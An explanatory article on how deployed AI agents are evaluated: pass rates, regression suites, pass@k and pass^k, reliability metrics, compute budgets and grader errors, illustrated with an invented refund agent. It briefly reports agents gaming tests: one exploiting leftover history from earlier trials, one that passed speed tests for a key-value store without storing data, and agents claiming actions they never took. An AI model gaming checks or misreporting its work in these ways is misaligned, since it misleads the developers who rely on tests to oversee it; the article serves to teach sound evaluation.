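# Pass rates and regression tests for deployed AI systems

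## How AI systems are tested before and after release

Developers test an AI system by giving it a set of tasks and checking the results against criteria they wrote beforehand. The pass rate is the share of attempts that meet the criteria. Developers run these tests before release and again whenever they change the system, because a change that improves one behaviour can damage another. Repeating old tests to look for such damage is called regression testing, which software engineers practised for decades before anyone built a product on a language model.

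Many of the systems now being tested are agents, which are language models with software that lets them take actions as well as write, such as looking up an order or paying out money. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its approach to testing agents in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* ("evals" is short for "evaluations"). It offers practitioners' advice based on the company's own products and its work with customers, rather than results from a controlled study.

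### One task, from input to report

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, read the refund policy, verify a customer's identity and issue refunds of up to $100 without a person's approval. In one of the shop's tests, a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked twelve days ago and asks for the money back. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days.

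A task is one test case with a defined input, starting state and success criterion. Here, the input is the customer's opening message, and the starting state is a copy of the shop's database that contains the kettle order and no refund. To succeed, the agent must verify the customer's identity, then issue exactly one refund of $64 on that order, then send a confirmation.

Each attempt at the task is a trial. The evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests, loads the clean database, starts the agent and delivers the message. A second language model usually plays the customer, so the agent can ask for an order number and get an answer. The harness keeps a transcript of every message and action. Anthropic distinguishes this transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the database when the trial ends, because an agent can report a booking or refund that it never made. The harness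 also has to wipe everything between trials. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes that earlier trials left behind.

A grader then decides whether the trial passed. Graders can be code, a language model or a person, and all three make mistakes. In the kettle example, code can inspect the database and the order of the agent's actions, while a model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly. The shop counts a trial as a pass only if every check succeeds. It runs five trials and four pass. The fifth fails because the agent issued the correct refund to the right person before verifying who was asking.

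A report lists the result on one line, next to totals for whole suites, which are collections of tasks with a common purpose.

| Line in the report | Tasks | Trials | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle, $64, within 30 days | 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Regression suite (includes the kettle) | 40 | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Capability suite | 30 | 150 | 57 | 38% |

Some reports give less detail, with only one line per task. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page on running tests automatically with every change to a program, shows a printout in which one task passes all four of its checks and the next fails after passing four of five. In this made-up example, someone had edited the written instructions for a coding agent, and the agent then produced code that copied a customer's name and phone number into a log. The failed check blocked the edit. Restoring a line in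 the instructions fixed the problem without any change to the model.

### The deployed system

A language model alone turns text into more text. It needs other software to open the shop's database and supply the refund policy. The customer uses the deployed system, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools, its settings, the surrounding software and the hardware that serves it. An important part of that software is the agent harness, or scaffold, which selects the text the model receives, carries out its actions and controls when to retry or stop. If the agent harness drops the early messages of a long conversation, the kettle's order number is lost with them, whichever model the shop uses. The evaluation harness is separate and belongs to the test.

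Changing the harness can have a large effect on scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a published suite that many developers share) of software engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness. This is a position paper, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose cases that support their argument.

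A broader analysis, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It examined more than 30,000 trials from 22 benchmarks and estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, which would also have to hold up when the harness changed, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. The system results matter more to the shop, which is interested in the system it runs rather than the model alone. These figures measure the stability of rankings, however, so a system that scored 98% might not score 98% again.

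The evidence for customer service is thinner. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four harnesses on a simulated retail desk. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by 0.267, but with 15 tasks and one trial of each, that is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

A developer who changes the harness has a new system to test. In February 2026, for example, the research group Epoch AI gave *SWE-bench Verified* a new version number on its website and dropped the older results from the main chart, after an upgrade to harnesses, test environments and limits on text length raised scores significantly.

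### Where regression testing comes from

The reasoning behind regression testing is older than the research on it. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks wrote that fixing one defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another. In theory, he wrote, programmers must therefore rerun all earlier tests after each fix, and in practice they must come close to that, which is very costly. He also reported an observation by Betty Campbell of MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Science that bugs found and solved in earlier releases tended to reappear in a new one.

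According to a short history by Hartmann (2012), a test architect at Microsoft, researchers began studying regression testing in the early 1980s, but software companies widely adopted their methods only in this century. NASA's *SWE-191* requires project managers to use regression testing to show that a change has not introduced defects into software that already worked or created a security vulnerability.

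In *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, Yoo and Harman (2010) noted that programmers increasingly built on components from other companies and could not see inside them to judge what an update might affect. This problem has since become more acute, and a language model that a shop rents from an outside provider is an extreme case. No one at the shop can read the model's code and work out which refund tasks a new version might fail, so the shop has to run the tasks to find out.

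Language models also break an assumption behind older testing practice, that the same input gives the same output. A model produces text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same kettle message can lead to a different conversation each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many different replies to one message may be acceptable, and a test may pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system. Conventional programs have such tests too, which engineers call flaky and try to get rid of, but in an agent the variation is part of the product.

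The definition of a regression therefore has to change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression between a traditional program *f* and its successor *f′* as any input *x* for which *f′(x) ≠ f(x)*, and one run is enough to find it. For an agent, a regression is a fall in the probability of passing, *p*(new) < *p*(old) − *δ*, where *δ* is the largest drop that the developer will tolerate. The developer has to estimate the probability from repeated trials, and the estimate may be too rough to show whether there is a regression, so Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail.

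### Capability suites and regression suites

The shop's report gave pass rates of 98% for one test suite and 38% for another. Readers can't tell whether either rate is good or bad without knowing why the tasks in that suite were included.

Developers run a capability suite to find out what a system can do. They fill it with tasks that the system often fails, so that there is room to improve, and Anthropic advises starting at a low pass rate. The shop's capability suite might include an order that arrived in two parcels, one of them damaged, which the customer had paid for partly with a gift card. Developers run a regression suite to find out whether the system still handles what it used to handle, and there Anthropic expects a pass rate close to 100%. A score of 38% on the capability suite means there is work to do, but on the regression suite it would be an emergency, and even 90% would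 call for an explanation. Descript, for example, which makes video-editing software, regularly runs one suite for quality and another for regressions.

A change in a regression score is more informative than the score itself. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, give the example of a small model that drops 20 points on a general-knowledge benchmark after its developers refresh the training data. The drop shows that something broke, whatever the score was. A regression suite can show that the behaviour it covers has not got worse, but a release can still be unsafe in ways that no task in the suite tests. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by the testing company Arize, therefore claims too much when it presents regression tests as the answer to "Is this release safe?"

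Once a system reliably passes a capability task, the task is no longer useful as a target, and developers can move it to the regression suite. Anthropic calls this graduation. For example, the two-parcel refund first tests whether the agent can handle such a case at all, and after graduation it tests whether the agent still can. The guide sets no threshold for the move, so each team has to choose its own.

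Graduation, or moving tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite, changes the pass rates even when the system stays the same. Suppose that a later version of the refund agent passes 75 of the 150 trials in the capability suite, or 50%. Ten of the 30 tasks pass every time, and the other 20 pass in 25 of their 100 trials. When the shop moves the ten tasks to the regression suite, the capability score halves to 25%, while the regression score rises from 196 in 200 (98%) to 246 in 250 (98.4%). Anyone comparing this month's figures with last month's needs to know whether each suite still contains the same tasks.

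The developer adds graduated tasks to a regression suite because the system has passed them, so a high score on the suite also partly reflects the developer's choice of tasks.

### Saturation

A suite with a 98% pass rate can show a decline but hardly any progress, because the score can rise by only two points. A capability suite with so little room for improvement has saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably distinguishes the best models. Qodo, a company that sells code-review software, had this problem when it tried Claude Opus 4.5. The new model seemed unimpressive on Qodo's tests, which were short coding problems, and the company saw the gains only after it had built longer tasks.

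A score can also level off because the remaining tasks are faulty. The best result on SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for coding agents, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited the tasks that models kept failing, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark because of these faults and because the problems had appeared in models' training data, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

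Opinions differ on how hard a capability suite should be at first. Ofir Press, one of the creators of the original SWE-bench, holds that a benchmark is useless from the start if the best model already scores 80% on it, and El Filali and Bedar recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Anthropic warns, however, that when a strong model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is usually broken. It recommends a reference solution, a worked answer that passes all the graders, to prove that the task can be solved. Tasks that the agent sometimes passes are probably more useful for a shop, which needs to know what to fix next more than it needs a test that will last for years.

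### Starting small and continuing after release

Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams put off testing, according to the guide, because they believe they need hundreds. Developers can draw tasks from their manual checks, known bugs and customer complaints, and can start with the failures that hurt users most. A small suite is reasonable early on, when each change to a system tends to have a large and obvious effect, but it can miss smaller regressions later. With 20 tasks and one trial each, the pass rate moves in steps of five percentage points, and a mature agent may get worse by less than that.

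A test suite built from past failures tends to be one-sided. If the shop collects only cases in which the agent wrongly refused a refund, it will tune the agent towards refunding everyone. The kettle task needs a counterpart in which the customer asks on day 45 and the agent should refuse. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its chat product, where it had to test both questions that Claude should look up and questions that it should answer without searching.

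Anthropic advises running automated suites on every change to the agent and every model upgrade, and running the regression suite continuously after launch to catch drift. Bhardwaj gives the hypothetical example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without telling anyone. After launch, developers can also use evidence that no test suite contains, such as logs of real conversations, complaints, and comparisons between versions on live traffic. This evidence shows what users actually do, but it reveals a failure only after a customer has encountered it.

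### The risk manager's questions

The risk manager, who must decide whether the refund agent may keep paying out money, reads the same report for a different purpose. El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment, which identifies possible harms, their severity and how much harm the organisation will accept, from evaluation, which measures whether the failures happen and how often. The risk manager has to connect the two, starting from a report that shows a 98% pass rate.

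Suppose a shop tests its customer service agent on 40 tasks, and the agent passes 196 of 200 trials, or 98%. The agent might fail two customers in every hundred, or it might fail one kind of customer nearly every time. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know who or what graded the trials and how often those grades are wrong. The reader also needs to know whether the tasks resemble what customers write, including messages sent at midnight, in Spanish, about an order someone else placed, and whether the tested system is the one now answering customers. If the score is 96% next month, the agent may or may not have got worse. If the agent passes a test based on last spring's double refunds, the shop may have fixed the fault or only the one conversation in the test. It would take far more than 200 clean trials to rule out an error that occurs once in ten thousand conversations and empties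 an account. If the shop raises the agent's limit from $100 to $1,000, parts of the test report may no longer apply.

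## Pass rates and what repeated attempts show

The pass rate for the cracked kettle task is the number of passes *c* divided by the number of trials *n*, which is 4/5, or 80%. It estimates *p*, the probability that the system passes this task on any single attempt, but with only five trials the estimate is rough.

A suite's pass rate is the average of its tasks' pass rates. If every task has the same number of trials, dividing all the passes by all the trials gives the same answer, so the shop can report 196/200 for its regression suite. If the numbers of trials differ, the two methods weight the tasks differently. Suppose an engineer investigating the kettle failure runs that task 100 times and the other 39 tasks five times each. Pooling the trials gives the kettle task about a third of the weight, while averaging by task keeps its weight at one fortieth.

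The suite's four failures can also be spread across tasks in different ways. One is from the kettle task. The other three may come from three different tasks, each of which passed four times out of five, or from a single task that passed only twice. The pass rate is 98% either way, but in the second case the agent usually gets one type of request wrong.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures describe what happens when a system attempts the same task *k* times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the *k* attempts passes, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability *p*, then:

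- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal *p*. With three attempts and *p* = 0.8, pass@3 is 0.992 and pass^3 is 0.512. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0.

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way of estimating pass@k in 2021, in *Evaluating large language models trained on code*. The models in that paper wrote short programs, and a programmer can easily generate many of them and keep one that works. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to simulated customers and changes records in a database. An airline or a shop has to apply the same policy to every customer, so one good result out of several is not enough.

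### Estimating both from a few trials

Replacing the unknown *p* in the formulas with the observed pass rate *c*/*n* overestimates pass^k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives better estimators for both measures, based on counting groups of trials.

Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. Of these groups, C(*c*, *k*) contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^k is their share of the total:

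C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

In the same way, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) groups contain only failures. Every other group has at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@k is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the shop runs a task ten times and eight trials pass. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten, and 56 of those groups contain only passes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467. Cubing the 0.8 pass rate gives 0.512 because it amounts to drawing three trials with replacement, which lets the same successful trial count two or three times. The pass@3 estimate is 1 because only two trials failed, so every group of three includes a pass.

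These estimators are unbiased, which means that if the shop repeated the whole evaluation many times, its estimates would average out at the true value. This is because any three of the ten trials, chosen before they are run, have a probability of *p*³ of all passing. The expected share of all-pass groups is therefore also *p*³, even though the groups overlap.

Squaring the observed pass rate can overestimate pass^2. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so the true pass^2 is 0.25, and there are two trials. They produce no passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and two passes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1 respectively, for a weighted average of 0.375. Counting the pairs in which both trials pass gives 0, 0 or 1, for a weighted average of 0.25.

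An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one evaluation. The kettle's five trials contain only one group of five, so its estimated pass^5 must be 0 or 1, and the single failure makes it 0. A useful estimate needs considerably more trials than *k*.

Pass@k also needs real trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some benchmarks for coding agents take one submission, count its unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) as if each were a separate attempt, and put those counts into the pass@k formula. A submission that passes 4 of 10 unit tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets a perfect 1.000, although both programs are broken. On simulated data, the mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct calculation gave 0.00 to 0.12. In a small trial on five real software tasks, an agent passed 80% of the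 hidden tests on average but solved only one task. The equivalent mistake at the shop would be to count a kettle trial that passed three of its four checks as three successes instead of one failure.

### Two agents with the same pass rate

Suppose two agents each score 80% on 100 tasks. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of passing each task on any attempt. The steady agent always passes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20.

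| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| Pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

The erratic agent has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%, on every task. The steady agent has a pass^5 of 100% on 80 tasks and 0% on 20, which averages 80%.

If five customers write to the erratic agent about identical cracked kettles, it has only a one in three chance of handling all five cases correctly. Someone who gets a wrong refusal can try again and will probably succeed, but two customers with the same claim may get different answers. The steady agent treats identical cases the same way. It always fails on the same 20 kinds of request, so trying again doesn't help those customers. The steady agent is easier for the shop to manage, because engineers can reproduce each failure and the shop can send those 20 kinds of request to a person in the meantime. The shop can't do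 this with the erratic agent, because its failures aren't limited to particular kinds of request.

Pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat its success on one task. Pass^5 is therefore not the chance that the next five customers will all be happy. If each of them brings a different request, picked at random from the 100 kinds, that chance is about 33% for both agents. To predict how many failures a day's messages will produce, the shop needs the ordinary pass rate and the mix of requests.

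The two agents also show why pass^5 and pass@5 must be calculated for each task before averaging. Raising the suite's overall 80% to the fifth power gives both agents a pass^5 of 33%, and putting 80% into the pass@5 formula gives both 99.97%. For the steady agent, the first figure is 47 points too low and the second is 20 points too high. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, calculating from the overall average underestimates repeatability and overestimates the benefit of retries. For the shop's regression suite, with five trials of each task, the estimated pass^5 is the share of tasks that passed all five. It is 90% if the four failures fell on four tasks, and 95% if they fell on two.

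Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, tested a Qwen model on about 500 tasks in five business settings, before and after further training. The average pass rate rose in all five settings, from 48% to 62% in banking support. Pass@5 showed no statistically clear change, and pass@20 was almost identical before and after, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The pass rate alone would not have shown that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, and added few new ones.

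### The dispute over pass@k

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agents, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that developers should rarely use pass@k. He calls it "exponentially forgiving", because some fairly small *k* will make almost any system look good. A twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on 20 succeeds on 5% of rolls, yet it has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. People who use agents remember the nine failures before a success, and their work often takes several steps that must all go right, which makes pass^k the better measure. Jiang and colleagues add that an engineer does not run a coding agent fifty times on one task and keep the best result, since each run takes time and money.

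Brooker accepts pass@k where the tasks are simple, a reliable evaluator checks the results and no person has to review the failures. With *p* = 0.8 and a perfect evaluator, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 99.2% and takes 1.24 attempts on average.

The benefit of retrying depends on how accurate that check is. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also a quarter of the incorrect ones. Each attempt then has an 80% chance of producing an accepted correct result, a 5% chance of producing an accepted wrong one, and a 15% chance of being rejected and retried. With up to three attempts, the success rate is 93.8%, rather than the 99.2% a perfect check would give, and further attempts cannot raise it above 94.1%. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a successful attempt, and its value is the same whether or not anyone can.

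The check must also come before the attempt has any effect. A developer can discard a program that fails its tests, but a refund to the wrong person has already left the shop's account. The refund agent could safely draft three replies and send the best one, but not pay three refunds and then choose among them.

Pass@k is useful in a capability suite, where a large gap between pass@1 and pass@10 shows that the system can find a solution but does not do so reliably. It is also useful when the person making the repeated attempts is trying to cheat the system. Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses a certain false claim 98% of the time. A fraudster who opens ten separate conversations has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of getting paid at least once. This is the fraudster's pass@10, which equals one minus the agent's pass^10 on the refusal task.

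Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k scores, and the model rankings based on them, are unstable when there are few trials. They propose a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (an assumption about *p* before any trials) and updates it with the results. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, eight passes in ten trials give a best estimate of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, and a 95% probability that *p* lies between 48% and 94%. They advise against declaring one model better than another while the models' intervals overlap.

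They tested the method on 11 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials of each problem, and counted the trials it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the Bayesian method needed about 44 trials on average, while the pass@k scores needed about 70. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method because the final order was that method's own ranking after 80 trials. However, the Bayesian method also settled faster in simulations where the true probabilities were known.

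With that neutral starting assumption, the Bayesian method always ranks models in the same order as the ordinary pass rate, so its advantage is the interval it gives around each score. It would give the erratic agent and the steady agent nearly the same score, so it does not replace pass^k for a team that cares about repeatability. Hariri and colleagues criticized pass@k for having no exact formula for its uncertainty, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one for both pass@k and pass^k.

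### How reliability has lagged behind accuracy

Agents' pass rates have risen quickly since 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University examined whether agents' reliability has kept pace. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, which are close to the refund agent's work. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

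Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed at random on 20% of calls, and with changed data formats. It asked the agents how confident they were in their results, and calculated twelve metrics from all of this.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
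| Robustness | Share of the pass rate that survives tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and actual success (calibration); higher confidence on passes than on failures (discrimination); the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations that occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average can hide rare and severe failures.

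To measure outcome consistency, the group calculates (2*p̂* − 1)² from each task's observed pass rate *p̂* and averages the results. A task that passes all five runs scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. A task that fails all five also scores 1, because the outcome was the same each time, so the measure means little without the pass rate. The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic agent would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs. With only five runs of each task, the erratic agent would average 0.49, because a task with an 80% chance of passing often passes five times in a row by luck. Scores from five runs therefore slightly overstate the consistency of inconsistent agents.

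Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard, shows that pass rate and reliability are only loosely connected. Pass rates range from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest pass rate has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that passes 71% of the time. Princeton also reports some results for the airline tasks alone in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

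| Model | Pass rate | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The pass rate almost quadrupled, from 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose by 0.07. The consistency scores are comparable in one respect, because the minimum possible score at either pass rate is 0.35, which an agent would get if it were equally likely to pass every task. Both models score well above that, so their failures are concentrated on particular tasks, GPT-5.5's only slightly more so. With 26 tasks, some of the difference may be chance.

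The overall score is weaker evidence of a lag than outcome consistency is. Robustness was already close to its maximum for the oldest of these models, so it had little room to raise the overall score. Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall gain, and it partly follows the pass rate. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier score exactly equal to its pass rate, and Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents were badly overconfident on these tasks. A badly overconfident agent gets a higher predictability score just by passing more often.

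The study's general finding that reliability lags behind accuracy still holds, but the ratios from an early version are out of date and should not be quoted. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (2026), Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported from that version that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA, the general benchmark, and one-seventh as fast on customer service. The final version reverses the order of the benchmarks, with moderate reliability gains on customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Between versions, the group added newer models, stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in files and online, and corrected its formula for outcome consistency. The old formula scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same result, so four passes out of five counted the same as three.

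Most agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but several lost accuracy when the group merely reworded the instructions, more so on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Results still varied when the group set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers are enough to change the course of a conversation, so the shop cannot make its agent repeatable with that setting alone.

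### The compute budget

Developers limit each trial's time, number of steps or number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). An agent that reaches the limit before finishing fails the trial, so the pass rate depends on the limit as well as on the agent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this matters by running up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, it allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per trial, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so the model could continue.

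Pass rates on several of the benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's own set of short cybersecurity tasks were solved only after the budget reached 10 million tokens. Models needed at least 30 million to complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exception was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code.

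Limits can also distort comparisons between models. Newer models generally made better use of a large budget than older ones, so a low limit understates the difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the budget where a score is taken, that score is a lower bound on what the model could do.

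Pass rates also depend on the rules for retrying, so the term can refer to quite different measurements in different reports. In one version of McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single trial, and the software reported whether each was correct until the model got one right. A pass under those rules means that the model eventually found the answer with the help of a perfect check, which is closer to pass@k than to success on the first attempt. In the other version, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. Repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks where they were studied, but knowing whether an answer was right helped much more on some than on others.

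AISI's main concern is that tests with small budgets will underestimate what a model could do for someone prepared to spend more. The refund shop could instead overestimate its agent if its tests have looser limits than its live service. Suppose it lets the agent take 40 steps in a test but cuts off real conversations after 15 to save money. The two-parcel refund may pass every time in the test but fail with customers because the agent runs out of steps before looking up the second parcel. The shop should test with the same limits and retry rules that customers will get, and report them next to the pass rate.

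## How a pass is judged and how the judgment goes wrong

A pass rate counts a grader's verdicts, which can be wrong in two ways. A false failure is a good trial that the grader fails, and a false pass is a bad trial that it passes. False failures make an agent look worse than it is. They waste engineers' time, can delay a sound release, and eventually lead people to stop trusting reported failures. False passes make an agent look safer than it is, so they are more dangerous for the risk manager.

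### What each kind of grader can check

A grader of the cracked-kettle task can look at the final state of the shop's database, the steps the agent took and the wording of its messages.

| Grader | Final state | Steps | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Is there exactly one refund of $64, on the right order? | Did the identity check come before the refund? | Does the message contain the right amount? |
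| Language model | Seldom needed | Did the agent have a good reason for an unusual step? | Did the agent explain the decision clearly? |
| Person | Is the expected state itself correct? | Would an experienced colleague object? | Would an upset customer accept this reply? |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where the task needs flexibility, and with people mainly to check the other graders. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers that don't match the pattern its programmer expected. Model graders can handle free text, but their verdicts vary from run to run. Anthropic suggests using a separate model grader for each quality being judged and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree, so a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

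Anthropic also advises grading the result rather than the steps the agent took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. The refund agent is a partial exception, because in the fifth kettle trial only a check on the order of the steps caught the fault. The shop should therefore check the steps its policy requires and let the agent choose the others.

Even a long list of checks can miss an error. Anthropic's guide gives a sample set for a refund task that requires an identity check, a refund of no more than $100, a confirmation and a final refund status of "processed". In the kettle example, those checks would pass an agent that refunded $90 for a $64 purchase.

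### Good work that fails

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the test. The grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After fixing the faults and switching to a less restrictive harness, Anthropic measured a score of 95%. Because the new score reflects both changes, the share of the 53-point gain due to the grading faults is unknown.

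Grading faults can also distort comparisons between models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that in several of its tasks the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions failed, so they did worse than models that ignored them.

Some failing grades are mistaken only from one party's point of view. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic describes the result as a better solution for the user, but an airline might not want an agent that finds loopholes for its customers. A team has to decide whose interests its tasks represent before it can call such a grade a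 mistake.

### Faulty work that passes

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) recounts an example that Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, gave at a conference that year. A coding agent was assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed its tests, but it no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value when a test requested it.

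*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this false pass to two gaps. A requirement gap arises when the written requirements omit or distort something that people want. Here, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. A model gap is a difference between the conditions a test assumes and those of real use ("model" here does not mean a language model). The test values were predictable, unlike real ones. Fixing one gap would have left the other open. For example, testing with unpredictable values would have exposed this program, but the requirement would still have been missing.

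Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, where a grader accepts work that breaks a written requirement under conditions the test is meant to cover. The shop would have one if its policy required exactly one refund but its grading code checked only that a refund existed. Even well-known benchmarks have this fault. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI screened its tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that rejected valid solutions, but 7.8% of the solutions that passed failed the software developers' tests.

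In principle, developers can close an evaluation gap, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two are closed for a system in a changing world. This is partly because people often learn what they want only after seeing the results. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need a person's approval until the agent has paid out its first four-figure sum. Adding AI reviewers doesn't solve this if they all read the same incomplete requirements.

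A grader can also notice a fault without anything happening. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read 100 of its test conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The automatic gate, the pass-or-fail verdict that could block a release, flagged none of them. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems.

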